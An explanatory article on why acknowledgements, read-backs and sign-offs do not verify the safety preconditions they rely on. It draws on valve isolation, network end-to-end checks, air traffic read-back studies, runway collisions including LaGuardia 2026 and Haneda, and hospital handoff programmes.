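# Acknowledgement without verification in safety-critical handoffs

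## What an acknowledgement tells the sender and what it does not

Acknowledgement without verification is a failure where one party to a dangerous operation passes something on, another confirms receiving or accepting it, and neither checks whether the fact they both rely on is true. It occurs in air traffic control, hospitals, railways, shipping and industrial maintenance, and can occur when people approve AI systems' actions. On 22 March 2026, a controller at New York's LaGuardia Airport cleared a fire truck to cross a runway while a passenger jet was about a quarter of a mile from landing on it. According to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, the truck began to move after its crew had read the clearance back. The jet and truck collided, killing both pilots.

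### A valve, a pipe and some vocabulary

A fitter at a chemical plant has to unbolt a pipe joint to replace a gasket. Someone must first close an upstream valve to hold back hot caustic liquid. The operator in the control room radios a field operator, "Close valve 12," and the field operator answers yes. The operator in the control room then tells a supervisor that the line is ready, the supervisor signs a form, and the fitter picks up a spanner.

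Each time the job moves along, a *handoff* passes a task, an object, a permission or responsibility from one person or system to another. The field operator's "yes" is an *acknowledgement*, a reply showing that someone received or accepted a message. A signature or a click can also be an acknowledgement. The closed valve is the *precondition*, what must be true for the next action to be safe.

*Verification* means getting evidence about the precondition itself, by looking, measuring or testing in a way that would give a different result if the precondition were false. Much of what people call checking does not meet this condition. For example, reading the label on valve 12 does not verify that the valve is closed, because the label is the same when the valve is open. Aviation uses the word more loosely. In the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), the standard vocabulary of American air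 traffic control, "verify" is a request to confirm information, so a pilot can answer "verify assigned altitude" by repeating a number.

A *clearance* is permission to proceed, given by someone with authority over a shared space or resource, but it does not establish that proceeding is safe. The FAA defines an air traffic clearance as an authorisation for the purpose of preventing collision "between known aircraft", and a controller can only keep a pilot clear of traffic that the controller is aware of. The definition also leaves the pilot responsible for requesting a different clearance if, in the pilot's opinion, the one offered would put the aircraft in jeopardy.

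A *sign-off* is a signature, tick or recorded approval stating that someone has done a check or task. The supervisor's form in the example is a permit to work, which sets out exactly what work may go ahead and when. The people doing the job sign a permit to show that they understand the risks and precautions, according to *Why are permit to work systems important?*, a guidance page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. A responsible person has the separate duty of checking safety at each stage, and HSE warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe.

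An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a file system, a browser or a database. A *permission prompt* is a request from the agent's software for a person to approve or reject a proposed action. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder on the grounds that a backup exists. Clicking "approve" permits the deletion but does not verify the precondition that there is a backup.

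### Four things a "yes" can mean

The control-room operator who hears "yes" could take it as any of these statements:

1. The message arrived.
2. The field operator understood it.
3. Valve 12 is closed.
4. Valve 12 will still be closed when the fitter loosens the bolts.

Valve 12 can easily be open even though the field operator has acknowledged the instruction to close it. The operator may think the message refers to a different valve 12, on the neighbouring production line. The operator may turn the right handwheel until it goes stiff, while grit under the gate keeps the valve slightly open. Or the valve may close properly and another crew may reopen it forty minutes later to flush a different pipe, before the fitter has found the right gasket. Any of these can happen without anyone lying or being careless with the radio.

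Pilots and controllers use separate words for receiving a message, agreeing to comply and answering yes. "Roger" means that the speaker has received all of the last transmission, and the FAA advises against using it to answer a yes-or-no question. "Acknowledge" asks the other person to confirm that they have received and understood the message. "Wilco" adds a promise to comply. These three words concern only the message or the speaker's intentions. "Affirmative" means yes, and it is the only one of the four that can assert a fact, such as that a valve is closed. It is only as reliable as the speaker's grounds for saying it, and a speaker can say it without having looked.

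American workplace law treats isolating a hazard and verifying the isolation as separate steps. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* is the federal rule for servicing machinery that could start up or release stored energy. It requires workers to shut the equipment down, operate isolating devices such as line valves, fix a lock or warning tag to each device, and relieve or restrain any remaining energy. Before starting, the worker who will do the job must verify that the isolation has worked. If energy could build up again to a dangerous level, an earlier check is not enough, and verification must continue until the work is finished or the energy can no longer reach that level.

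### What an unchecked reply is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put a number on the difference between a reply and a check. Suppose that before any reply there is a 1% chance that valve 12 is open. The chance that it is open once the control room has heard "yes" is

P(open | yes) = P(yes | open) × P(open) ÷ [P(yes | open) × P(open) + P(yes | closed) × P(closed)]

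where the upright bar reads "given". If the field operator has not looked, the answer does not depend on the valve. Say that "yes" comes back 98% of the time in either case. Then the top line is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, the bottom line is 0.0098 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.98, and the result is 0.01. The danger stays at 1%. Any other figure in place of 98% gives the same answer, since it cancels. Three more people adding signatures on the strength of that "yes" would not move it either.

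Now let the fitter do a test. Between the valve and the joint there is a small bleed point, and the fitter opens it from a safe position to see whether liquid keeps flowing. Suppose that this catches 90% of open valves (it misses some because debris blocks the bleed) and raises a false alarm for 2% of closed ones, when leftover liquid drains out for longer than expected. These rates are invented for the example. Over 10,000 such jobs the results would be:

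| | Valve open | Valve closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Test raises an alarm | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Test finds nothing wrong | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |

Of the 9,712 jobs that pass, 10 have an open valve. The formula gives the same result, 0.10 × 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.001 / 0.9712 = 0.00103. A clean test therefore cuts the chance of an open valve from 1% to about 0.1%, or one job in 971. The test also causes 198 needless stoppages. Only 90 of the 288 alarms, or 31%, come from a valve that is really open, so an alarm is far from proof. But a fitter who stops on an alarm only loses some time, while one who proceeds on a false "yes" may be sprayed in the face with caustic.

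The low figure also applies only at the time of the test. If there is a 0.5% chance that someone reopens the valve between the test and the loosening of the first bolt, the risk when the bolt is loosened is back up to about 0.6%, and most of it arose after the test. Testing closer to that moment or locking the handwheel would reduce this added risk, but a more sensitive test would hardly help.

An acknowledgement adds nothing only if "yes" is equally likely whether the valve is open or closed, which is seldom exactly true. Sometimes the valve is open because the radio was off and nobody heard the instruction, so no "yes" comes back. Suppose this explains 5 of every 100 open valves, while the other 95 and every closed valve come with a "yes". Hearing "yes" then lowers the chance that the valve is open from 1% to 0.95%. The gain is very small because the reply only rules out failures that prevent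 a reply. The sender would hear the same "yes" if the receiver closed the wrong valve, the gate jammed or someone reopened the valve later.

A worthless reply can still change behaviour. OSHA requires employers who rely on tags to teach workers that a tag is only a warning, without the physical restraint of a lock, and that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". If the fitter would have opened the bleed point but skips it because the form is signed, the acknowledgement has made the job more dangerous than no reply would have.

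### The end-to-end argument

Designers of computer networks ran into the same problem. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some communication functions can be complete and correct only with the knowledge and help of the application at the end points. The network may offer a partial version, which may save time, but it cannot replace the application's own check.

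"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example moving a file from computer A to computer B without damage. A program on A reads the file from disk and sends it over the network in packets, and a program on B reassembles the file and writes it to B's disk. The network may lose or alter packets, but even a perfect network would not prevent the other possible faults. The disk at A may return bad data, software at either end may garble the file while copying it, a processor or its memory may make a brief error, or one of the machines may crash halfway through.

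Saltzer and colleagues put the check at the end of the transfer. The original file is stored with a checksum, a number computed from its contents that would almost certainly change if the contents did. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A, which compares the two. The transfer counts as done if they match and starts again if they differ, and neither outcome depends on knowing which step failed.

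They gave an example from their own university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of what happens otherwise. A network there checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the machines that join one local network to another. Programmers knew about this check and assumed that transmission was reliable. But the check did not cover data while it was inside a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it handled. Over time this corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files by hand with old printed listings.

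The passage on acknowledgements describes the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned a short packet to the sender each time it delivered a message. The packet confirmed that the message had reached the target machine. This was never very useful for applications, which need confirmation that the target machine *acted* on the message, since "all manner of disaster might have struck" between delivery and action. The useful reply is "I did it" or "I didn't", and only the application at the far end can generate it.

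Saltzer and colleagues also consider an alternative in which the receiving machine accepts responsibility for the action when it accepts the message. They grant that this is enough for some applications. In a plant, someone who replies "wilco" accepts the same responsibility, and most work relies on this. It may not be enough if the receiver can fail or refuse, and it is not enough if the action should happen only when several other parties have succeeded in theirs, as when a fitter needs all three valves shut.

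With the pipe, though, "I did it" is still only a report. A field operator who has shut the wrong valve will say it in good faith. The file transfer uses a stricter check, since the checksum is computed from the stored file and would differ if the file were damaged. The closest equivalent in the plant is a check at the bleed point. Saltzer and colleagues caution that identifying the right ends takes some care, and here the end is the joint that the fitter is about to open. Looking at a control panel light or the handwheel is a check partway along, like the checks between gateways. A test right beside the joint can expose a wrong valve, a leaking valve or a reopened one without anyone having to guess which fault occurred.

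### What acknowledgements are good for

Acknowledgements are still necessary. If a network loses one packet in every hundred, a file of 100 packets will arrive whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets about once in 23,000 attempts. A program that relied on the final checksum alone, and started again after each failure, would in practice never finish the larger file. If the receiver acknowledges packets as they arrive, the sender can resend only the missing ones, and the final checksum can then verify the whole file.

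The internet still works this way. The IETF's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the standard that governs most reliable traffic on the internet, gives every byte a sequence number. Acknowledging a number means that all the bytes before it have arrived. The sender can then drop those bytes from its retransmission queue, and the receiver can use the numbers to recognise duplicates. Two computers also exchange acknowledgements before sending any data, to agree on their starting numbers. These acknowledgements make delivery dependable, but they confirm only receipt.

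Between people, a missing acknowledgement is often more useful than one that arrives, because a control-room operator who hears nothing knows to call again or send someone. When the receiver repeats an instruction back, the sender can catch a mishearing before anyone acts on it. A signed permit shows who has taken on the job, and HSE values permits for helping managers, operators and maintenance crews communicate and for keeping one job from interfering with another.

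A reply is worth more when messages are often lost. Saltzer and colleagues recall an early time-sharing computer at MIT that printed "wait" on the terminal whenever a user entered a command. They distrust intermediate acknowledgements of this sort, but allow that this one had some value in the system's early days, when crashes and communication failures were frequent. In the valve example, if lost messages accounted for 80 of every 100 open valves instead of 5, hearing "yes" would lower the risk from 1% to 0.2%. Better radios lose fewer messages, so a larger share of the remaining risk comes from problems at the valve, which the reply can't reveal.

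## Reading instructions back: what the procedure catches and misses

In a read-back, the recipient repeats the content of an instruction to the person who gave it, which "roger" does not do. Suppose an air traffic controller tells flight 432 to descend to 10,000 feet. The pilot repeats the instruction along with the flight's call sign. The controller then compares the repetition with the original, a step called the hearback, and corrects the pilot if the two differ. The exchange takes a few seconds and needs no equipment beyond the radio. Because it only compares what the two people said, it can expose a miscommunicated instruction but not the presence of another aircraft already at 10,000 feet.

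### The loop, step by step

A controller who means to assign an altitude of 10,000 may say 11,000 instead. The pilot can't know which was meant, so only the controller can catch the slip when giving the instruction, unless the altitude is odd enough for the pilot to query it.

Reading an instruction back exposes mishearings. A pilot who has to repeat an altitude may also realise that they didn't take it in, and ask for it again. But a read-back only works if it includes the details that could be wrong. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) gives examples from reports that pilots and controllers filed about their own mistakes. One first officer asked to fly direct to a navigation point. The controller answered "unable", the captain heard "when able", and the first officer acknowledged with just the flight number, which gave the controller nothing to correct.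 In another case, a controller told a pilot to turn to heading 270 and the pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took both numbers for headings, but the pilot meant altitudes and descended from 31,000 feet towards 27,000, too close to other traffic. Including the word "heading" or "altitude" in the read-back would have exposed the confusion.

During the hearback, when the controller listens to the pilot's readback, the controller can catch a wrong number, a reply from the wrong aircraft or their own earlier mistake. Controllers usually listen while planning their next transmission. One controller missed an error while briefing a replacement, as a supervisor passed on news of a change in runway use.

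The correction is a new instruction and can fail in the same ways as the old one. *Expectation Bias Wins Through*, a summary of a Singaporean inquiry by Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI), describes such a failure at Changi Airport on 19 May 2025. A controller had cleared a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 737 to line up on the runway, then cancelled the clearance when the captain asked for two more minutes. The captain read this back as "cleared line-up and wait". The controller noticed immediately and said "hold at Holding Point T2", but only the last three words went out over the radio. The captain took them as permission and taxied past a row of red stop lights onto the runway, while another aircraft was still taxiing clear after landing. Nobody was hurt. Singapore's controllers are now instructed to begin with the action they want, such as "Hold position", and to give the cancellation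 and the reasons later in the message.

### How often read-backs are wrong and controllers miss it

The basic counts come from tapes of ordinary radio traffic and are now between 20 and 33 years old. For *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1994) had a former controller and two pilots review about 49 hours of tape from ten American control towers, half from busy periods and half from moderately busy ones. The tapes contained 8,444 substantive controller messages, such as clearances to land or instructions to change frequency. Pilots read back 28% of these in full and 37% in part. They answered another 27% with "roger" or something similar and 7% with a click of the microphone, so the controller had no readback to check for about a third of the messages.

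Nineteen read-backs contained an error, and controllers missed seven of them (37%). With so few errors, the true share could plausibly be from about 16% to 62% (a 95% confidence interval). The count of 19 is also a minimum, because the tape shows no error when a pilot mishears an instruction and answers only "roger".

Cardosi also tested whether longer messages led to more mistakes, counting every detail the pilot had to remember as one piece of information. "Cleared to land runway two niner" has two pieces, and adding "left" makes three. Messages with one piece produced no wrong read-backs. The rate stayed between 0.1% and 0.4% for messages with two to six pieces, rose to 0.8% at seven and 1.8% at eight, and then fell to zero at nine or more. These rates show little pattern. Cardosi's earlier study of aircraft en route between airports found a much clearer one. In that study, pilots gave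 a wrong read-back or asked for a repeat after 1% to 3% of messages with up to four pieces, but after 8% of those with five or more. The pattern was probably weaker near airports because pilots who know an airport often expect what the controller is about to say, which makes even a long taxi instruction easy to remember if they have heard it before.

Cardosi and her colleagues later put several of these tape studies side by side. Controllers missed about a third of wrong read-backs overall, but the share depended heavily on what they were controlling:

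| Type of control | Wrong read-backs that controllers failed to correct |
|---|---|
| En route between airports | 11% |
| Tower (take-offs and landings) | 37% |
| Approach and departure | 40% |
| Ground (taxiing aircraft) | 50% |

A later study, *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006), found a far worse record. It covered just over 50 hours of approach and departure control, recorded at five of the busiest American facilities between October 2003 and February 2004. Pilots had become more thorough and now read back 83% of messages in full. But about 6% of read-backs contained at least one error, and controllers let 665 of the 723 errors (92%) pass.

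Much of the gap comes from strict scoring. Prinzo and colleagues counted it as an error if a pilot left out a word such as "heading" or gave only some of the digits. Omissions made up 461 of the 723 errors, and controllers corrected only eight of them, presumably because most did not seem worth the airtime. More lenient scoring lowers the error rate from 6% to 1.3%. Strict scoring does not explain the whole gap, though. When pilots gave a wrong number, controllers corrected only 38 of 128 cases. They therefore missed 70% of these errors, while controllers in the earlier approach-control tapes missed 40% of all errors. Some of the controllers in the later study may have seen on their displays that the aircraft was doing the right thing, which an audio tape can't show. Because the two studies counted errors differently, we can't tell from these figures whether hearback got worse between the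 1990s and 2004.

Message length mattered more in these tapes than in Cardosi's towers. Pilots made errors in 3.8% of read-backs when the message covered one topic, such as speed or altitude, and in 25.7% when it covered four. The increase appeared among arriving aircraft but not departing ones. A companion study, *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), covered 51 hours of en route traffic from 2006. It found that 67% of pilots' responses left something out and 4% contained a wrong or transposed item. It recommended that controllers put no more than three topics in one transmission.

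### When the pilot correctly repeats the wrong instruction

Tapes show how often errors happen but seldom why. To find causes, Cardosi and colleagues examined 386 reports that pilots and controllers submitted between 1991 and 1996 to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary American scheme. The reports described 407 communication errors. In 47% of these, the pilot read back the instruction incorrectly and the controller failed to correct it, and in 25% the pilot gave no read-back.

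The three most common causes were similar call signs on the same frequency (15% of the reports), pilots hearing what they expected to hear (13%), and controller workload (11%). In the call-sign cases, a pilot typically accepted an instruction meant for another flight. A busy controller is also likely to talk faster. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, when the same controller gave the same complex clearances at 210 words a minute instead of 156, the share that led to a wrong read-back or a request for a repeat rose from 5% to 12%.

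These percentages cover only errors that somebody thought worth reporting, so they don't show how often each kind happens. Altitude errors, for example, were among the rarest on the tapes but the most common in the reports, because flying at the wrong altitude gives a pilot a reason to file one.

Cardosi and colleagues classed a further 18% of the errors as "hearback type II", in which the pilot correctly repeats what the controller said, but the controller had meant to say something else and does not notice. The group also includes a few cases where a pilot announced a problematic intention and the controller let it pass. One controller gave an aircraft an initial heading of 200 degrees instead of 050, heard the pilot repeat 200, and did not notice the mistake. Of the 73 reports of type II errors, 32% described aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow.

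A controller's own mistake is harder to catch than a pilot's, because when the pilot repeats it accurately, the instruction and the read-back match. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise controllers to check the read-back against the flight strip, the written record of what each flight is supposed to do. That works if the record is right. One controller gave an aircraft a clearance to 14,000 feet that was meant for another flight of the same airline. The controller also entered the wrong altitude in the aircraft's label on the radar screen, so the instruction, the read-back and the label all agreed.

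### Using speech recognition to listen for errors

Software could help check read-backs. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) describes a system designed at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the FAA. The system transcribes both sides of the radio traffic, uses call signs to match each instruction with its read-back, and compares their meanings. If they differ, or if the pilot has not read anything back, it waits briefly and sounds an alert if the controller has not made the correction.

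It is difficult to decide which differences between an instruction and its readback matter. Chen and colleagues looked at 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at New York's Kennedy Airport and found many mismatches that controllers had sensibly ignored. In one, the pilot changed the order of a taxi instruction and left out a right turn, but there was only one quick way to the runway and the pilot had named the correct runway. They called speech recognition accuracy promising but in need of improvement. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2017, but better transcription alone will not show whether an omission is harmless or dangerous.

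False alarms are a worry even with a good detector, because wrong read-backs are so rare. At the rate in the towers Cardosi studied, 10,000 messages would contain about 22 of them. A detector that caught 90% of errors and raised false alarms on 2% of correct read-backs, the same invented rates as in the fitter's bleed-point test, would produce about 20 real alarms and 200 false ones. Controllers would already have caught most of the 20 errors, so perhaps seven of the 220 alarms would flag one they had missed.

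Most uncorrected errors do no harm. Chen and colleagues estimated that American towers have one runway incursion, meaning an aircraft or vehicle on a runway where it should not be, for every 163,000 errors that controllers miss. This probably understates the risk. They assumed one wrong read-back per hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, day and night, but Cardosi's tower tapes, which left out the quiet periods, had only about 0.4 an hour. If there were fewer errors but the same number of incursions, each error would be at least two and a half times as likely to lead to an incursion as they estimated, though the chance would still be very small.

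A detector that only compares the two transmissions would also miss every type II error in which the pilot accurately repeats the controller's words. To find those errors, it would need information about what the controller intended or where the other aircraft were.

### The right words with the wrong meaning

Expectation bias is the tendency to hear or see what one expects, and to act on it. Sometimes it causes a wrong read-back, which gives the controller a chance to correct it. In three well-known runway collisions, however, the crew read the instruction back correctly, or almost correctly, and then did something it did not permit.

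The worst case was at Tenerife on 27 March 1977. A KLM Boeing 747 stood at one end of a foggy runway while a Pan Am 747 taxied towards it along the same runway. The controller gave the KLM crew a route clearance, which told them what to do once airborne. It included the phrase "right turn after take-off", but it was not permission to take off. The first officer read the route back and added words that most transcripts give as "we are now at take-off". By then the captain had begun to accelerate. The first officer apparently meant that they were taking off, but the controller understood that they were waiting in position and answered "OK".

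The controller then told KLM to stand by for take-off, and at the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard little but a squeal after the controller's "OK". The collision killed 583 people. Pilots and controllers now use "take-off" only to give, repeat or cancel a take-off clearance, and otherwise say "departure".

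The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a collision at Houston's Hobby Airport on 24 October 2023 that followed an unambiguous instruction. At 15:18:01 the controller told the crew of a Hawker business jet to "line up and wait" on runway 22, which means to enter the runway and wait there for a take-off clearance. Three seconds later one of the pilots read this back correctly. The crew then took off without a clearance, and the Hawker's wing hit the tail of a Citation Mustang, a smaller jet that had just landed on a crossing runway. Nobody was injured.

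Both pilots remembered hearing a take-off clearance, but the tower recordings show that the controller had not given one to them or anyone else at that time. The investigators attributed the false memory to expectation bias and thought a distraction had probably made it worse. The take-off speeds had vanished from the crew's displays, and the pilot at the controls felt rushed. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, as the two had about 52,000 flying hours between them.

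The read-back could not have prevented this, because the misunderstanding either came after it or didn't show in it. The controller had every reason to think the crew would wait, until a colleague watching the runway saw the Hawker moving and raised the alert. The controller called for it to stop at 15:19:47, 13 seconds before the collision, and again five seconds later. A ground radar alarm sounded between the two calls. The pilots were dealing with two warnings in the cockpit and did not respond.

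Of the three cases, the Haneda collision in Tokyo on 2 January 2024 casts the most doubt on relying on read-backs. A controller told the crew of a Japan Coast Guard turboprop that they were "number one" and should taxi to holding point C5, which is short of the runway. The transcript that Japan's transport ministry released shows that the crew repeated both parts correctly. "Number one" meant first in the queue to depart. The Asia Business Daily's *Mistaking 'Number One' for 'Takeoff Clearance'* reports that the captain told investigators he took it, together with the taxi instruction, to mean that he should enter the runway. The co-pilot had the same impression, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024).

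The coast guard crew taxied onto the runway and stopped. About 40 seconds later, according to the aviation magazine Airways, a landing Japan Airlines Airbus A350 hit their aircraft. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died. All 379 people on the A350 escaped before fire destroyed it.

A second progress report, from December 2025, focused on the control tower. A monitoring system had detected the aircraft on the runway and put a warning on the controller's screen, but nobody acted on it. The authorities have since added an audible alarm, according to The Japan News' *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026). Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026), prepared for a regulators' conference that September while the investigation was still open, lists three probable factors: the coast guard crew believed they had clearance to enter, the tower did not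 know they were there, and the A350's pilots did not see them until just before impact. Japan is also extending runway status lights, which warn pilots directly that a runway is in use.

Restating an instruction in one's own words can give the controller a chance to catch a misunderstanding. At Haneda, if the coast guard crew had said what they were about to do ("entering the runway") instead of repeating what they had heard, the controller could have objected. Restating does not always work, though. The KLM first officer did roughly that at Tenerife, and the controller took his words to describe a different situation. It would not have helped at Houston, where the pilots probably agreed with the controller until some time after the read-back.

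### Read-back in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed the procedure for spoken messages, such as a laboratory technician phoning a ward with a dangerously high potassium result or a doctor ordering a drug aloud during an emergency. Listeners can mishear these messages because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, as do many drug names. In the early 2000s the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring staff who receive spoken orders or critical test results to write them down and read them back.

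*Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger et al., 2004) examined 822 calls from laboratories at three healthcare institutions. Asking the person who took the call to repeat the message, which takes a few seconds, revealed 29 errors, or 3.5% of calls. The figure leaves out any errors that the laboratory staff failed to notice in the read-back, and the aviation tapes suggest that there may have been some. The study also had no comparison group from which to estimate how many patients the corrections saved from harm.

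The evidence on reading back spoken information in an emergency comes from simulators. In *Read-Back Improves Information Transfer in Simulated Clinical Crises*, Boyd and colleagues (2014) gave nurses and anaesthetic assistants facts about a patient at the start of 88 simulations, then had them call in an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. Anaesthetists were about eight times as likely to know an item afterwards if they read it back as if they made no reply, and about three times as likely if they replied without repeating it. Some of this difference must be selection, because people repeat the things they were listening to, and an anaesthetist busy with a failing airway neither repeats a fact nor remembers it. Only a trial that assigned some anaesthetists to read back and others not to could separate selection from the effect of reading back.

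Type II errors can also occur in spoken medical orders. A doctor who says the wrong dose or names the wrong patient will hear the nurse repeat the mistake accurately. It will be caught only if the doctor compares the reply with what the patient needs, or if the nurse knows enough to object.

### I-PASS and the receiver's summary

When one hospital doctor takes over from another, there is too much to repeat word for word. I-PASS, a programme that American and Canadian paediatricians developed for these handoffs, has the receiver summarise instead. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points and the plan, and asks questions. This tests understanding better than an exact repetition does, because people can repeat a phrase correctly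 and still misunderstand it, as at Haneda.

Starmer, Spector, Srivastava and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested the programme at nine hospitals by comparing 10,740 patient admissions from before and after its introduction. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, or 30%. Harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed, which is some evidence that patients were not simply less ill in the second period. Handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

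These are good results for the programme, but they do not show what the receiver's summary contributed. The hospitals introduced all five parts of I-PASS together, along with standard written handoff documents, training in teamwork and communication, feedback from senior doctors who observed handoffs, and a campaign to sustain the programme. Doctors then included more of the key information in every part of the handoff, both spoken and written. A better action list might have prevented many of the errors even if the incoming doctor had only nodded. The study also had no comparison hospitals without the programme over the same months, so other improvements in care could account for part of the change. The fall in errors was statistically significant at only six of the nine sites.

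To measure the effect of the summary alone, researchers would need to train every team in the first four parts of I-PASS and randomly assign only some of them to add the fifth. They could then count errors where the incoming doctor misunderstood the plan separately from errors where the outgoing doctor had the facts wrong. A summary should reduce the first kind but not the second. If the outgoing doctor says that a patient with a penicillin allergy has no allergies, an incoming doctor who restates this accurately only repeats the mistake.

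## Clearances repeated correctly although the way was not clear

In the LaGuardia collision of March 2026, the fire crew correctly read back their clearance to cross runway 4. But the controller had cleared a jet to land on the same runway two minutes earlier, and the jet was now 130 feet above the ground.

### Twenty seconds at LaGuardia

An aircraft on the ground near Terminal B had declared an emergency, and seven vehicles set out to reach it along taxiway D, which crosses runway 4. Their first call to the tower coincided with another transmission and did not get through. By the time the controller asked which vehicle needed to cross, the jet was only a mile and a half from the crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), pieced together what happened from radio recordings, flight data and surveillance video:

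| Time | Event | Seconds to impact (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | Controller clears the jet to land on runway 4 | 137 |
| 23:36:51 | Red runway entrance lights come on at taxiway D | 33 |
| 23:37:04 | Controller clears the truck to cross | 20 |
| 23:37:07 | Truck's crew read the clearance back and start moving | 17 |
| 23:37:12 | Controller makes the first stop call | 12 |
| 23:37:17 | Jet's main wheels touch down; truck is past the hold line | 7 |
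| 23:37:20 | Controller makes the second stop call | 4 |
| 23:37:21 | Entrance lights go out | 3 |
| 23:37:24 | Collision | 0 |

Before clearing the truck, the controller needed to know whether anything was about to use the runway. The tower's surface display showed the jet's position, and the jet's lights were probably visible from the window too, since it was night and visibility was seven miles. About eight seconds after clearing the truck, the controller told it to stop, so the information was easy to get. Looking before giving the clearance would have taken a second or two.

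A row of red lights in front of the truck's crew warned that an aircraft was about to use the runway. The lights had been on for 13 seconds when the controller gave the clearance, and they stayed on for 14 seconds after the truck began to move. The system automatically turns off the lights at each crossing two or three seconds before the landing aircraft gets there, though some trade reports wrongly said that someone had switched them off. When they went out, the truck was at the runway's edge and travelling at about 30 mph. The NTSB has not yet explained why the truck did not stop for the lights.

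The crew could also have looked along the runway towards the approach. The driver of Truck 7, another vehicle in the group, heard the controller clear them to cross, then saw the jet and called "stop stop stop" on the radio. There is no recording of the fire crews' own channel, so the NTSB can't say how many seconds were left when she called. But her account shows that someone in the convoy could see the jet. Truck 1, the one that crossed, also had a tablet that showed aircraft and vehicles on the airport. It could alert the crew that they were approaching a runway, but it couldn't predict a collision.

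The jet's pilots had the least opportunity to check. Their cockpit voice recorder picked up the truck's request and the clearance, so both were audible in the cockpit with about 20 seconds left. A crew can normally still abandon a landing at 130 feet. To do so here, the pilots would have had to notice a message addressed to someone else, realize that it concerned their runway, and act on it in the last seconds of a night landing. The preliminary report includes no cockpit conversation showing whether they noticed.

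### The stop calls and the missing alarm

At 23:37:12 the controller was giving a taxi instruction to another aircraft and went straight on to tell the truck to stop. The operator of the truck's water turret remembered hearing "stop stop stop" but didn't know whom it was for. He realised it was for his crew only when he heard "Truck 1 stop stop stop", and then noticed they had entered the runway.

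A second before the first call, the truck was moving at 11.5 mph and was about 410 feet from the runway. If we allow the driver 1.5 seconds to react and assume braking at 0.4 g (both guesses for a heavy truck on a wet surface), it could have stopped in about 40 feet. At the second call it was moving at 29 mph, had just over 100 feet left, and would have needed about 130 feet to stop. On these assumptions, only the first call came early enough to keep the truck off the runway.

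The tower also had a surveillance system, ASDE-X, which tracks ground traffic using surface radar and transponder signals. It sounds an alarm when it predicts a conflict, but no alarm sounded that night. None of the seven vehicles carried a transponder, so the system could detect them only by radar. They were waiting close together, and their radar returns kept merging and separating. At the time of the accident, the display showed two targets on that part of the taxiway instead of seven. Without a reliable track for Truck 1, the software could not compare its path with the jet's.

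The same system switches on the red entrance lights, which worked. The lights depend only on the aircraft using the runway, but the alarm also needed a track for the truck. The alarm's silence was therefore very weak evidence that the runway was clear.

Two controllers were in the tower, the normal number for that shift. One handled aircraft on the ground and was also in charge of the shift. This controller had been dealing with an aircraft that had rejected two take-offs, and then with the emergency at Terminal B, which meant talking to the aircraft's crew, the ramp staff and the fire service. The runway controller therefore also took over transmitting on the ground frequency. The runway controller had about 18 years' experience and had been at the position for 42 minutes.

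In August, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported that the FAA wanted to dismiss two other controllers, who had allegedly gone home about an hour early that night. It is unclear whether having them there would have changed who was working the radios. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no probable cause, and in late August ABC News reported that the final report was 12 to 24 months away.

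### "Traffic in sight" over the Potomac

At LaGuardia, the controller gave permission without checking the runway. On 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk and a regional jet collided about 278 feet above the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. In that case, the permission depended on a check that a Black Hawk pilot said he had made.

Under *visual separation*, a pilot who can see the other aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies. Without it, controllers there would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Approving visual separation saves time and airspace, but the pilot must be looking at the right aircraft, and the controller usually has only the pilot's report to confirm that.

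The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes an exchange about two minutes before the collision. The controller told the helicopter crew about a jet just south of the Wilson Bridge, at 1,200 feet and "circling" to runway 33. The crew did not hear the word "circling" because of radio interference. The jet was still 6.5 nautical miles away when the instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller approved the request.

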